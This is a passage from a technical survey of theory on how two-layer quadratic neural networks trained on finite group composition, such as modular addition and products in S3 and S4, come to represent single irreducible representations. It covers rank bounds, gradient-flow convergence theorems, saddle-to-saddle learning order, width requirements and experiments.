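For the product, the array splits into one part per irrep, and computing each part amounts to multiplying d × d matrices. The obvious method takes d³ products, but Strassen showed in 1969 that 2 × 2 matrices need only seven instead of eight. Let m(d) be the smallest possible number for real d × d matrices. Shutman and colleagues prove these bounds on the rank of each part:

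| Irrep of dimension d | Bound on the rank | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real | m(d) | 7 for the two-dimensional irrep of S3 |
| Complex, with its conjugate | 3m(d) | 3 for one frequency in modular addition |
| Quaternionic | 8m(d/2) | 8 for the two-dimensional irrep of the quaternion group |

The bound of 3 for a frequency implies that six quadratic neurons suffice, the same number as in the smaller maximum-margin construction. On S3, Strassen's method reduces the width for the non-trivial irreps from 18 to 2(1 + 7) = 16. But one of its seven products adds the two diagonal entries of each matrix before multiplying, so the neurons for that product have Fourier matrices of rank two. These can't be best neurons, so a network based on Strassen's method is narrower but has a smaller margin.

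To test the bounds, Shutman and colleagues trained Hadamard networks on single irreps, with 20 to 100 runs for each width. Once the width reached the theoretical bound, at least one run usually had a loss close to zero. Gradient descent can therefore find schemes for multiplying matrices that use as few multiplications as Strassen's.

Networks trained on all irreps together needed slightly more width than the sum of the bounds for the individual irreps. For S4 that sum is 55, using a known scheme that multiplies 3 × 3 matrices with 23 products. The median loss was 0.002 at width 55 and 0.0000003 at width 64. However, correct answers don't require exact computation, since the median accuracy was already 99% at width 24.

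In these runs, each neuron ended up in one irrep. Shutman and colleagues prove that once every neuron is in a single irrep, gradient descent on the full table keeps it there, because neurons in different irreps have orthogonal weights and so don't affect each other's gradients. They also sketch a calculation suggesting that small deviations from this state shrink. They leave open why training from random weights reaches this state, even for addition modulo a prime.

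## Gradient flow drives each neuron to one representation

He and colleagues explain why neurons with random initial weights end up in single irreps, a question Shutman and colleagues left open. For a simplified form of training on any finite group, they show that each neuron's weights change to increase that neuron's own trilinear score, and that with probability one they converge to a single irrep and its conjugate.

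### Two stages of training

The network is the two-layer quadratic network, with a positive scale sᵢ for each neuron and an average in place of the sum:

f(a, b)[c] = (1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))² wᵢ(c).

The vectors u, v and w always have length 1, so they set only directions, and the scale sets the size. Each vector starts at a uniformly random point on the unit sphere. Training minimizes cross-entropy on the full multiplication table. In the first stage, gradient flow changes only the directions, with every scale fixed at the same small value s. In the second stage, only the scales change.

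Every output lies between −4s and 4s, so while s is small, the logarithm in the cross-entropy is close to log |G| plus the average output. With this replacement, the loss summed over all pairs becomes

constant − (2s/m) Σᵢ T(uᵢ, vᵢ, wᵢ),

where T is the trilinear score. Each term contains the weights of one neuron only, so no neuron affects another's gradient. The theorem can therefore treat one neuron at a time, and the number of neurons only changes the speed.

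### The convergence theorem

Let U, V and W be the Fourier matrices of u, v and w at an irrep ρ. Theorem 4.3 of He and colleagues says that, for almost every random start, each neuron converges under the approximate loss to a state with two properties:

- **Single irrep.** All Fourier matrices vanish except those at one non-trivial irrep and its conjugate.
- **Rank-one alignment.** At that irrep, U, V and W have rank one, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two: W of VU, U of V*W, and V of WU*.

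For abelian groups, the matrices are single numbers, and the three relations reduce to the phase rule θ_u + θ_v = θ_w. For larger irreps, they mean that three vectors p, q and r describe the whole neuron. Up to positive factors, and taking real parts if the irrep is complex,

u(a) = r*ρ(a)q, v(b) = q*ρ(b)p, w(c) = r*ρ(c)p.

For the two-dimensional irrep of S3, p, q and r are directions in the plane of the triangle. The value v(b) measures how far p points along q after the permutation b moves it. Likewise, u(a) measures how far q points along r after a moves it, and w(c) measures how far p points along r after c moves it.

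These neurons have the highest score available within their irrep, but another irrep may have a higher score. The rank-one claim again needs an exception for quaternionic irreps. The proof rules out higher ranks by shifting weight between directions within an irrep, but for a quaternionic irrep some of these shifts would make the weights complex. The neuron still converges to one irrep, but its matrices have rank two.

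### Five classes of critical points

In the Fourier basis, the flow at each non-trivial irrep is

dU/dt = (2s|G|/m) (V*W − (T/|G|) U),

with WU* in place of V*W for V, and VU for W. The first term couples the three vectors and the second keeps their lengths at 1. At the trivial irrep, only the second term appears.

The score never decreases along the flow, and it is bounded because the vectors have fixed length. A neuron could still drift forever along a continuous family of critical points. He et al. rule this out with a known result for analytic functions, which applies because the score is a polynomial. It guarantees that the path has finite length, so the path converges to one critical point. They sort the critical points into five classes. The examples here are for Z5.

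| Class | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negative score | −1.58 | Cosines at one frequency, with the sign of w reversed |
| 2. Zero score, trivial irrep only | 0 | Three constant vectors |
| 3. Zero score, some non-trivial irrep | 0 | u at frequency 1, v at frequency 2, w constant |
| 4. Positive score, total rank above one | 1.12 | Equal parts of frequencies 1 and 2 in all three vectors |
| 5. Positive score, one irrep, rank one | 1.58 | Aligned cosines at one frequency |

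(The total rank counts a conjugate pair once.)

The first two classes can attract only exceptional starts. Consider the gap between the squared sizes of U and V at some irrep, or between those of U and W. The coupling term changes all three squared sizes at the same rate, so it cancels out of the gaps. What remains multiplies every gap by the same factor,

exp(−(4s/m) ∫ T dt).

If a neuron ends at a negative score, its score was negative throughout, because the score never decreases. The factor then grows exponentially, which is impossible for vectors of length 1 unless every gap was zero at the start. If a neuron ends in class 2, its score was never positive, so no gap can have shrunk. But the non-trivial parts vanish at the end, so their gaps must have been zero from the start. Random initial vectors have unequal sizes at every irrep with probability one, so neither case occurs, with probability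 one.

Points in classes 3 and 4 are saddles, from which the score curves upward in some direction. In the example for class 3, adding a little of frequency 1 to both v and w raises the score in proportion to the product of the two additions, because u already has this frequency. In the example for class 4, moving weight from either frequency to the other raises the score.

The equations for class 4 determine every possible score. They require all nonzero singular values of the Fourier matrices to be equal, even across irreps, so the score is √(|G|/D), where D is the sum of dimension times rank over all irreps, counting conjugates separately. On S3 this gives five positive values.

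| Content of u, v and w | D | Score | Local maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign irrep | 1 | 2.45 | Yes |
| Two-dimensional irrep, rank one | 2 | 1.73 | Yes |
| Sign irrep and two-dimensional irrep, rank one | 3 | 1.41 | No |
| Two-dimensional irrep, rank two | 4 | 1.22 | No |
| Sign irrep and two-dimensional irrep, rank two | 5 | 1.10 | No |

Some starting points flow into a saddle even though it has an upward direction. To show that these starting points have zero volume, the proof by He and colleagues uses the center-stable manifold theorem, which says that the points that stay near a saddle forever lie on a surface of lower dimension, and therefore of zero volume. There can be infinitely many saddles, since phases can vary continuously, but countably many neighbourhoods cover them all, so countably many surfaces are enough. Any starting point that converges to a saddle must reach one of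 these surfaces after a whole number of time units. Running the flow backwards from each surface for each whole number of time units gives countably many sets of zero volume, and their union also has zero volume. A random start therefore converges to a saddle with probability zero, which leaves only class 5.

The argument does not bound how long this takes. Gradient flow that starts close to one of these surfaces can stay near a saddle for a long time before leaving.

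### Tian's energy function

Tian had classified the features of single neurons nine months earlier, starting from squared loss. In Tian's account, the output layer first fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. The gradient reaching each hidden neuron then depends approximately on that neuron's activations alone. This requires the activations of different neurons to be nearly uncorrelated. In a run on addition modulo 71 with 2,048 neurons, they remained nearly uncorrelated throughout training, with errors of up to 8%.

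Each neuron's input weights then change to increase Tian's energy function. Tian's Theorem 2 shows that if u and v have a combined length of 1 and the group has M elements, every local maximum lies either in one real irrep of dimension d, with energy M/(8d), or in a pair of conjugate complex irreps, with energy M/(16d). For addition modulo 5, both frequencies have energy 5/16.

The proof bounds the energy by a constant times Σ c²/d, where d is the dimension of each irrep and c is its share of the neuron's squared length, with the shares adding up to 1. If a neuron lies entirely in one irrep, moving a small share ε to others lowers this sum by an amount proportional to ε and adds back only an amount proportional to ε². The local maxima are therefore exactly the neurons that lie in a single irrep, whatever its dimension.

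The 2025 proof reaches the right main conclusion but gets several details wrong. It drops a factor of 2 from the cross term, so for the activation x² the energies should be four times larger, M/2d and M/4d. For example, the sign neuron on S3 has energy 3, not 0.75. The ratios between the energies of different irreps don't change.

For irreps of dimension above one, the proof also uses the trace of a matrix where it should use the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so it overlooks the effect of rank. By this argument, the character of the two-dimensional irrep of S3 would be a local maximum, although a rank-one neuron in the same irrep has twice the energy. The theorem's condition that v(b) = ±u(b⁻¹) at every maximum is also too restrictive for modular addition, because the energy doesn't depend on the phases of u and v.

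The later classification by He and colleagues supplies the missing condition. If u and v are at a local maximum of the energy, adding the best output vector w gives a local maximum of the trilinear score. By the classification, this maximum must belong to class 5.

### Phases and the contest between frequencies

He et al. give convergence rates for abelian groups, assuming that both inputs share one weight vector (u = v), that no non-trivial irrep is its own conjugate (so |G| is odd), and that u and w start with equal strength at each frequency. The theorem treats phase alignment and competition between frequencies separately, assuming in each case that the other process has finished.

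For a neuron with a single frequency, let δ = 2θ_u − θ_w be the phase error. With the time unit τ = m/(s√(2|G|)), the flow becomes

dδ/dt = −(3/τ) sin δ,

so tan(δ/2) shrinks by a factor of e³ in each time unit. An error of 90 degrees falls to 1 degree after 1.6τ, and an error of 179 degrees after 3.2τ. An error of exactly 180 degrees never changes, since the neuron is then at a critical point with negative score.

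If all the phases are already aligned, the frequency with the greatest initial strength comes to dominate the neuron. The logarithm of the ratio between two strengths changes at a rate proportional to their difference, so the ratio of the stronger to the weaker keeps growing. Suppose a neuron for addition modulo 5 contains only frequencies 1 and 2. If one starts 10% stronger than the other, it becomes 100 times stronger after 7.6τ, while a 1% initial advantage takes 10.8τ to grow that large.

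He, Wang and colleagues (2026) first described this competition in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, a paper on cyclic groups published four months before the general theorem. They call it a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initialization determines which frequency dominates. In their analysis, the frequency with the largest initial magnitude and the smallest phase error grows exponentially faster than its competitors.

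A weaker frequency can overtake a stronger one if its phase is better aligned, because a frequency's growth is proportional to the cosine of its phase error δ. Suppose that frequency 1 starts 10% stronger than frequency 2 but has a phase error of 120 degrees, while frequency 2 is aligned. Frequency 1 falls behind after about 0.1τ. After that, it could not catch up even if it became perfectly aligned, because the stronger of two aligned frequencies always grows faster.

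In an earlier paper, He and colleagues trained 512 neurons on the full table for addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended with one frequency, and all 11 frequencies appeared. Each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, and among neurons with the same frequency, the input phases were spread almost evenly around the circle. These networks used ReLU activations and the AdamW optimizer, so the pattern also appears outside the theory's setting of quadratic activations and gradient flow.

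### The combined output of many neurons

A single neuron with one frequency cannot solve modular addition, so the theory must also describe the whole population of neurons. Theorem 5.1 of He and colleagues gives the distribution of neurons in an infinitely wide network with shared input weights, for abelian groups of odd order. Every non-trivial irrep is equally likely, and the phase is uniformly distributed and independent of the irrep. This follows because the random initialization is symmetric across frequencies and phases.

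Averaging over this distribution gives an output proportional to

2·[c = ab] + [c = a²] + [c = b²] + constant,

where a bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The right answer has the highest peak, but there are secondary peaks at the squares of the two inputs. In modular addition, these are the doubles 2a and 2b.

Take the pair (1, 3) modulo 5. The right answer is 4, and the doubles are 2 and 1. The average over phases at one frequency is proportional to

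2cos(2πk(4−c)/5) + cos(2πk(2−c)/5) + cos(2πk(1−c)/5).

Averaged over k = 1 and 2, each cosine becomes 1 where its argument is zero and −1/4 elsewhere. The factor in front is (2/5)^(3/2)/4, or 0.063.

| Answer c | Sum | Output at scale 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (right answer) | 2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1.5 | 0.095 |
| 2 (double of 1) | −1/2 + 1 − 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 1 (double of 3) | −1/2 − 1/4 + 1 = 0.25 | 0.016 |
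| 0 and 3 | −1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1 | −0.063 |

The secondary peaks halve the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. If the two inputs are equal, all three peaks coincide at the right answer, and the margin is four times as large as in the table.

The peaks come from sharing the input weights. The square of u(a) contains a wave with twice the phase of u. This is also the phase of w, so the wave's product with w does not average to zero over the phases. If u and v have independent phases, the phase of w is their sum and the squared terms average to zero, as in Gromov's explicit weights. He and colleagues describe the same secondary peaks for networks with separate input vectors, although the input phases were independent in their own experiments on such networks. With independent phases, the peaks should fade as the number of neurons grows.

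### Perfect accuracy and the growth of the scale

At the end of the first stage, the outputs are still small and the loss has hardly changed. For the output in the table, the right answer has a probability of 22% at scale 1 and 99.9% at scale 100.

Theorem 4.5 covers this second stage when all neurons share one scale. It assumes that the infinitely wide network assigns its highest output to the right answer for every pair. With enough neurons, of order log |G| for a fixed probability of failure, the scale grows at least logarithmically with time, and the loss falls at least as fast as a constant divided by time.

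He and colleagues prove the assumption about accuracy only for abelian groups of odd order, and observe it in experiments on a non-abelian group. A symmetry argument appears to extend it to every finite group when the inputs have separate weight vectors. The distribution of random starting weights doesn't change if we relabel a, b and ab as gak, k⁻¹bh and gabh. Gradient flow commutes with this relabelling, so the distribution of trained neurons doesn't change either. Averaged over all neurons, the squared terms must therefore give every answer the same output, and the neurons of each irrep ρ must contribute a positive multiple of the real part of χ(abc⁻¹), where χ is the character of ρ.

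This real part is largest when c = ab, and every wrong answer has a smaller value for at least one irrep. Each irrep attracts some share of the neurons, because its best neurons are local maxima of the score. The right answer therefore has the highest output in a wide enough network. The argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the shares, which remain unknown in general.

### Experiments on groups of 15 and 21 elements

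He and colleagues tested the abelian predictions with 1,024 neurons on Z3 × Z5, the group of pairs of a number modulo 3 and a number modulo 5. This group has 14 non-trivial irreps, which form seven conjugate pairs. After the first stage, each neuron had one frequency, and its output phase closely matched the sum of its two input phases. Each conjugate pair appeared in nearly the same number of neurons, and the input phases were evenly spread and independent of each other.

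The non-abelian test used a Frobenius group with 21 elements, generated by x and y with x⁷ = y³ = e and yxy⁻¹ = x². Besides the trivial irrep, this group has a conjugate pair of one-dimensional irreps and a conjugate pair of three-dimensional ones. The test could therefore cover matrix-valued and complex irreps together, which was not possible with the symmetric groups in the margin experiments.

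Each of the 20 neurons shown in the paper used one conjugate pair. To measure how close each active Fourier matrix was to rank one, He and colleagues divided its second-largest singular value by its largest. This ratio fell towards 0 during training. The cosine similarity between each matrix and the product of the other two rose towards 1, and the network reached 100% accuracy. In the second stage, the loss fell towards 0 and the scales grew logarithmically, whether or not the neurons shared one scale.

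These measurements include the rank, which the margin experiments on S3, S4 and S5 did not examine. But the runs used the same two-stage procedure, quadratic activation and full table as the theory, so they mainly test whether the theory's approximations affect the result.

### From the approximate loss to ordinary training

The convergence theorem describes the approximate loss as time goes to infinity, while the link to the true cross-entropy covers only finite times. If two flows start from the same weights and follow the two losses, Proposition 4.2 bounds the squared distance between corresponding vectors by

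s(e^(Ct/τ) − 1),

where C is a constant. On the time scale τ, the approximate flow doesn't depend on s. We can therefore first choose a time at which it is very likely to be close to a single irrep, and then choose s small enough to make the bound negligible. At that time, the true flow is also close to a single irrep.

The required scale s may be very small for large groups. A random vector spreads its length over all the irreps, so the winning frequency starts with a strength of order 1/√|G| and typically needs a time of order √|G| τ to dominate. The bound is therefore useful only if s shrinks roughly exponentially in √|G|. This is a worst-case estimate, and the true flow may stay close at much larger scales.

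The bound also doesn't show that the true flow stays near its single-irrep state. Small corrections from the true loss probably can't move a neuron to another irrep, because moving a little weight out of its irrep lowers the score. But they could accumulate over a long time and change the neuron's phases, because the score stays the same when the phases of u, v and w shift together in a way that still satisfies the phase rule.

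Separating directions from scales is a larger departure from ordinary training. With fixed lengths, a neuron that has aligned with an irrep can't grow, so the outputs stay small and the other neurons train unaffected by it. In ordinary training, the neurons that align first also grow first, and their outputs can reduce the loss and change the other neurons' gradients before those neurons have aligned with an irrep.

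## Learning representations one at a time from small initial weights

When neurons can turn and grow at the same time and the initial weights are very small, training is often saddle-to-saddle, meaning that the loss stays almost flat for a long time, drops suddenly and flattens again. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern with a simplified model of training. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti and colleagues) uses that model to predict the order in which a two-layer network learns the irreps of any finite group.

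### Dormant and active neurons

Alternating gradient flow calls a neuron dormant while its weights are close to zero and active once they are large enough to affect the output. It repeats two steps:

1. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, the average inner product between its output and the network's remaining error. It also grows, at a rate that depends on its utility. Dormant neurons don't affect each other, because their outputs are negligible.
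2. When a neuron reaches length 1, it becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they reach a minimum of the loss, and the error that is left defines a new utility for the dormant neurons.

The growth is sudden because a quadratic neuron's output is cubic in its weights. If its utility U is constant, its length r follows dr/dt = 3Ur², so 1/r falls at a constant rate. A neuron that grows from length 0.01 to 1 takes about half of that time to reach 0.02, and it grows from 0.1 to 1 in the last 9%.

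Kunin and colleagues prove that gradient flow converges to this scheme as the initial weights go to zero, but only for diagonal linear networks, which are linear models where each coefficient is a product of two weights. They use the scheme as an approximation for modular addition and leave a general proof open. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) also describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole course of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

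One difficulty is that quadratic neurons don't align before they grow. In a diagonal linear network, shrinking the initial weights makes alignment faster relative to growth, so in the limit every neuron aligns before any becomes active. For a quadratic neuron, shrinking the initial weights slows both processes by the same factor, so its random starting direction affects when it becomes active, however small those weights are.

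### Addition modulo 20 with three frequencies

To make the network learn frequencies in a clear order, Kunin and colleagues replace the one-hot inputs with shifted copies of a list x of p numbers. They represent a by x shifted by a places, and train the network to output x shifted by a+b places. In their example, p = 20 and x is a sum of cosines at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with amplitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

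The highest utility at a frequency is proportional to the cube of its coefficient. For each frequency, the table gives this utility, the earliest time at which a neuron of initial length 0.01 could become active if it were aligned from the start, and the loss once the network has learned that frequency. The loss starts at 6.56.

| Frequency | Coefficient | Highest utility | Earliest activation | Loss afterwards |
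|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 11 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 87 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 694 | 0 |

A network with 18 neurons learned the frequencies in this order. Its neurons ended up grouped by frequency, with different phases within each group. A numerical simulation of the scheme from the same initial weights closely matched the training run.

The loss levels in the table assume that a group of neurons becomes active at once, but the scheme activates neurons one at a time. Eight ninths of a single neuron's mean squared output is unwanted waves, so one neuron at frequency 1 could reduce the loss only from 6.56 to 6.01. Six neurons can reduce it to 1.56 because they can cancel each other's unwanted waves.

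The paper also wrongly states that the utility has local maxima only at the strongest frequency. The utility is cubic in the weights, so every frequency in x is a local maximum, just as every non-trivial irrep is a local maximum of the trilinear score that He and colleagues study. Some neurons can therefore align with frequency 3 or 5 from the beginning, and frequency 1 is learned first because the neurons aligned with it grow faster.

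### Composing k elements of any group

Marchetti and colleagues extend the analysis to sequences g₁, …, g_k from any finite group G. An encoding vector x assigns a real number to each group element, and the input for g is the rearranged list with x(gh) at position h. The network must output the list for the product g₁…g_k. Each neuron sums k inner products, one per input, and applies a polynomial σ of degree k with leading coefficient 1 and σ(0) = 0. Training minimizes the squared loss over all |G|^k sequences.

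The order depends on the Fourier matrices of the encoding, x̂[ρ] = Σ_g x(g)ρ(g⁻¹), here without the factor 1/|G|. The theory assumes that x has mean zero and that each matrix is either zero or invertible. According to Theorem 4.1, the neuron with the highest utility uses the unlearned irrep (and its conjugate) that has the largest value of

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (Cd)^((k−1)/2),

where ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, d is the dimension, and C is 1 for real irreps and 2 for complex ones. These scores must all be different, apart from conjugates. The power k+1 arises because the encoding enters once for each of the k inputs and once for the target. (For quaternionic irreps, C should also be 2, since real weights can't have rank one there. The paper's rule gives 1.)

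The proof is by induction, and one cycle goes as follows:

1. Suppose that the network has learned some irreps exactly. The remaining error is then the part of the target in the other irreps.
2. Expand σ for a dormant neuron. As with the squared terms for two inputs, any term that leaves out one of the inputs drops out of the utility. Only k! times the product of all k inner products is left.
3. The Fourier transform turns the utility into a sum with one trace per unlearned irrep. Like the trilinear score, this sum is largest when all the neuron's weight is in one irrep, here the one with the highest score.
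4. A group of neurons aligned with this irrep becomes active. By Theorem 4.3, if there are at least (k+1)2^k d^(k+1) of them and they stay in the irrep, they minimize the loss only by cancelling all their unwanted terms. Together they then compute exactly the part of the target in that irrep and its conjugate.
5. That part disappears from the error. Neurons in different irreps have orthogonal output weights, so the new group doesn't disturb the earlier ones, and the cycle starts again.

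### An order of acquisition for S3

One encoding of S3 has the value 17 at the identity, −4 at each of the two three-cycles and −3 at each of the three swaps. Its mean is zero, its coefficient at the sign irrep is 18, and its Fourier matrix at the two-dimensional irrep is 21 times the identity matrix.

| Irrep | Score, k = 2 | Score, k = 3 | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 18³ = 5,832 | 18⁴ = 104,976 | 27 |
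| Two-dimensional | 21³/√2 ≈ 6,549 | 21⁴/2 ≈ 97,241 | 147 |

For two elements, the network should learn the two-dimensional irrep first, which should reduce the loss from 174 to 27. The output is then 14, −7, −7, 0, 0, 0, while the target is 17, −4, −4, −3, −3, −3. Learning the sign irrep should then reduce the loss to 0 by adding 3 to the first three values and subtracting 3 from the others.

For three elements, the order is reversed, and the loss should fall from 174 to 147 and then to 0. The network first learns the irrep that reduces the loss least, because the order depends on how quickly a single small neuron can grow, not on how much a full set of neurons can eventually reduce the loss.

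With a mean-centred one-hot encoding, every non-trivial Fourier matrix is the identity, so only the denominator of the score matters. The network should therefore learn low-dimensional irreps first. The sign irrep scores 1 for both k = 2 and k = 5, while the two-dimensional irrep scores 0.71 for k = 2 and 0.25 for k = 5.

### Ties between irreps

On a cyclic group of odd order, one-hot inputs give every non-trivial irrep the same score, 2^(−(k−1)/2). If the order is even, the alternating wave scores 1 and comes first, but all the others tie. The assumption of distinct scores therefore fails for the standard modular addition task whenever there are two or more non-trivial frequencies besides the alternating wave, and the theorem gives no basis for a strict order. Ties are also common on other groups. For example, S5 has two non-trivial irreps of dimension 4 and two of dimension 5.

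Marchetti and colleagues report that the network tends to learn irreps of similar strength at the same time. They avoided this in the experiments that show clear steps by choosing encodings with well-separated coefficients.

In *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching*, Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026) prove results for a related model whose neurons multiply their inputs, as in u(a)v(b)w(c). The weights are complex, so a single neuron can learn a whole frequency without leaving unwanted waves. The inputs are one-hot, the loss is squared, and training follows ordinary gradient flow on the full table.

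Each neuron has one "activation clock" per frequency, which runs out when the neuron would suddenly grow at that frequency if this neuron-frequency pair evolved alone. In the limit of initial weights going to zero, training goes through the clocks in the order they run out. When a clock runs out, its neuron learns the frequency unless it has already learned another frequency or another neuron has already learned the same one. The remaining clocks keep running without resetting.

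For modular addition, the clocks are independent and have the same distribution, so the network learns the frequencies in random order. The loss curve is still predictable when the modulus is large. Suppose there are as many neurons as frequencies, and that a fraction ℓ of the neurons and the same fraction of the frequencies are still free. The next clock to run out then leads to learning with probability ℓ², so ℓ = 1/(1+s) after an average of s clocks per neuron have run out. The network has learned half the frequencies at s = 1 and 90% at s = 9.

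Yarotsky and colleagues also show that components of unequal size need not be learned in order of size, because the learning times also depend on the random initialization. For the encoded task, a rough calculation gives an activation time proportional to 1/(c³r) for a neuron that starts aligned, with equal strength r in all three weight vectors at a frequency with coefficient c. With coefficients 10 and 5, the weaker frequency can be learned first only if its best neuron starts about eight times stronger, which is unlikely. With coefficients 10 and 9, it only needs to start about 37% stronger. The ordering formula is therefore reliable only when the scores are far apart.

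When the weights are real, a frequency and its conjugate form a block that several neurons must learn together. Yarotsky and colleagues only conjecture the dynamics in this case, and they expect the learning stages of different blocks to overlap.

### Staying aligned during growth

Theorem 4.3 relies on Assumption 4.2, that newly active neurons stay in their irrep while they grow. Kunin and colleagues present this as proved for modular addition, but their proof misses a term. The gradient of a quadratic neuron's input weights contains the cube of its own input wave, and

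cos³(z) = (3cos(z) + cos(3z))/4.

A neuron at frequency 1 is therefore also pushed along frequency 3 if the encoding contains that frequency, as in the example modulo 20. The push vanishes once the neurons in the group have cancelled each other's squared terms, but generally not before.

Marchetti and colleagues assume alignment. They prove that the part of the loss that comes from products of all the inputs never pushes a neuron out of its irrep, so only the unwanted terms can. They also measured the share of each neuron's weight that lay in its dominant irrep during training, and found that it was larger when the initial weights were smaller.

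### The other premises

The induction needs squared loss because the error is then the target minus the output, and learning one irrep leaves the rest of the error unchanged. With cross-entropy, the error depends on the predicted probabilities, so once the outputs are no longer small, learning one irrep also changes the gradients at the others.

The activation must contain a term of degree k, which supplies the product of the inputs. In runs on cyclic groups, GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, behaved much like a polynomial for k = 2, and so did tanh for k = 3. GeLU has no cubic term in its expansion around zero, and with k = 3 the network seemed to learn several irreps at once. The same seemed to happen for k = 2 with tanh, whose expansion has no quadratic term. ReLU also behaved like a polynomial, although it has no such expansion at zero.

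Approaching the limit of vanishing initial weights makes training very slow for long sequences. For a sequence of k elements, making the initial weights ten times smaller makes the first plateau about 10^(k−1) times longer, which is a factor of 10 for two elements and 10,000 for five. In their largest set of experiments, Marchetti and colleagues accordingly raised the initial scale from 0.01 for k = 2 to 0.1 for k = 5.

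### Why two layers need so many neurons

Like the maximum-margin networks for sums of k inputs, this construction builds each product of k numbers from 2^(k−1) powers of sums. For three numbers,

24xyz = (x+y+z)³ − (x+y−z)³ − (x−y+z)³ + (x−y−z)³.

Marchetti and colleagues cite a result in algebra showing that fewer powers can't give the product for all values of the variables. A complex irrep also needs k+1 copies with different phases, to remove terms in which some inputs are conjugated.

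On a cyclic group, the construction therefore uses (k+1)2^(k−1) neurons per frequency. For sums modulo 47, it uses 920 neurons for four inputs and 2,208 for five, compared with 2,944 and 11,776 in the maximum-margin construction of Li and colleagues. On S3, where all irreps are real and no copies are needed, it uses 18, 68, 264 and 1,040 neurons for k = 2, 3, 4 and 5.

The paper calls the exponential factor optimal in general, but the algebraic result covers only pure-power activations on arbitrary real inputs. A network only has to be correct on a finite set of inputs, and the theory allows any polynomial of degree k as the activation. For the product of three bits ±1 with sum s, one neuron with activation z³ − 7z is enough, rather than four, since s³ − 7s equals six times the product.

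To test the width formula, Marchetti and colleagues trained 2,205 networks on cyclic groups with 2 to 22 elements, sequences of two to six elements, and 18 to 378 neurons. They used one-hot inputs, the Adam optimizer and fresh batches of 1,000 sequences. Each run stopped when the loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps. (The paper describes the activations as quadratic, which can be right only for k = 2, because squares can't produce a product of three inputs.)

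The width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly as the formula predicts. Somewhat narrower networks often found good partial solutions, but their training was unstable. There is less evidence for long sequences, because at k = 6 the formula requires more than 378 neurons for every group with four or more elements. The paper calls the formula a lower bound, although its derivation shows only that this width is sufficient.

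### Recurrent and deep networks

Deeper networks can avoid the exponential width because group composition is associative. A two-layer quadratic network can compose two elements and output the encoding of their product, which can serve as an input to the next composition.

Marchetti and colleagues build a recurrent network that processes the sequence from left to right. At each step, its mixing matrix decodes the hidden state into the encoding of the product so far and re-encodes that product as the left input for the next composition. The network has at most on the order of |G|^(3/2) hidden neurons, regardless of k. The mixing matrix has one block per irrep, so the network composes each irrep separately.

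The second construction composes neighbouring pairs of elements in parallel, then pairs of the results, and so on, which takes log₂ k layers for k elements. For eight elements of S3, the recurrent network needs 18 hidden neurons and seven steps, and the parallel one needs layers of 72, 36 and 18 neurons. The two-layer construction with eighth powers would need 65,664 neurons.

These constructions show that efficient solutions exist, but nobody has proved that gradient descent finds them. Recurrent networks trained on pairs of numbers under modular addition learned irreps one at a time, and their mixing matrices became approximately block-diagonal. Marchetti and colleagues call this partial evidence and say that developing a theory of the training dynamics of deep and recurrent networks is a major open challenge.

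## Which representations a trained network keeps

The margin and dynamics theorems both predict that each neuron learns one irrep, but they seem to differ on which irreps the whole network learns. For S4, the group of permutations of four objects, the margin theorem of Morwani et al. predicts that every non-trivial irrep is present. The theory of Marchetti et al. for small initial weights predicts a preference for low-dimensional irreps. He et al. trained wide networks on S4 and found that more neurons learned higher-dimensional irreps.

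These claims concern three different quantities: the order in which irreps enter the network's output, each irrep's share of the neurons, and the set of irreps present at the end of training. The claims about order and neuron shares are compatible, but the claims about the final set of irreps conflict.

### Three predictions for S4

S4 has a trivial irrep, a sign irrep, one irrep of dimension 2 and two of dimension 3. The table gives the predictions for one-hot inputs.

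| Irrep | Best score of one neuron | Place in the learning order | Expected share of initial squared length | Neurons in the explicit maximum-margin network | Share of total cubed length at the maximum margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 4.90 | First | 4.2% | 2 | 2.6% |
| Two-dimensional | 3.46 | Second | 16.7% | 16 | 15.0% |
| Each three-dimensional | 2.83 | Last (tied) | 37.5% | 54 | 41.2% |

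The trivial irrep has the remaining 4.2% of the initial squared length.

Morwani et al. and Marchetti et al. both construct networks in which the number of neurons for an irrep grows with the cube of its dimension. A network can therefore learn the sign irrep first and still use most of its neurons for the three-dimensional ones.

### The head start of large irreps

Neurons don't prefer the sign irrep, although the best scores alone would suggest that they do. He et al. attribute this to the random initial weights. A random vector of length 1 in 24 dimensions has, on average, 1/24 of its squared length along each axis of any orthonormal basis. An irrep of dimension d has a block of d² dimensions, so its expected share is d²/24. Each three-dimensional irrep therefore starts with, on average, nine times the squared length of the sign irrep.

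As on S3, a neuron that mixes two irreps moves to the peak on the side of the minimum where it starts, even if the other peak is higher. Between the sign irrep and an aligned rank-one part of a three-dimensional irrep, the minimum is where the sign irrep has a quarter of the squared length. On average, the sign irrep starts with a tenth of the squared length in these two blocks, which is below a quarter and therefore on the three-dimensional irrep's side.

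This comparison overstates the head start, because the three-dimensional block starts with full rank and the neuron ends with rank one. A d × d Fourier matrix is a sum of d rank-one parts, and its singular values are the sizes of these parts. At the start, the expected average of the squared singular values is 1/|G|² for every irrep. The largest singular value matters most, and it tends to increase with the number of singular values, d. For real irreps of a large group, its average is about 0.80/|G| in dimension 1 and 1.25/|G| in dimension 2, and it approaches 2/|G| in high dimensions. Higher-dimensional irreps have an advantage, but it levels off as d grows, so their shares of the neurons need not be proportional to d². This estimate doesn't account for how well the matrices of u, v and w are aligned at the start.

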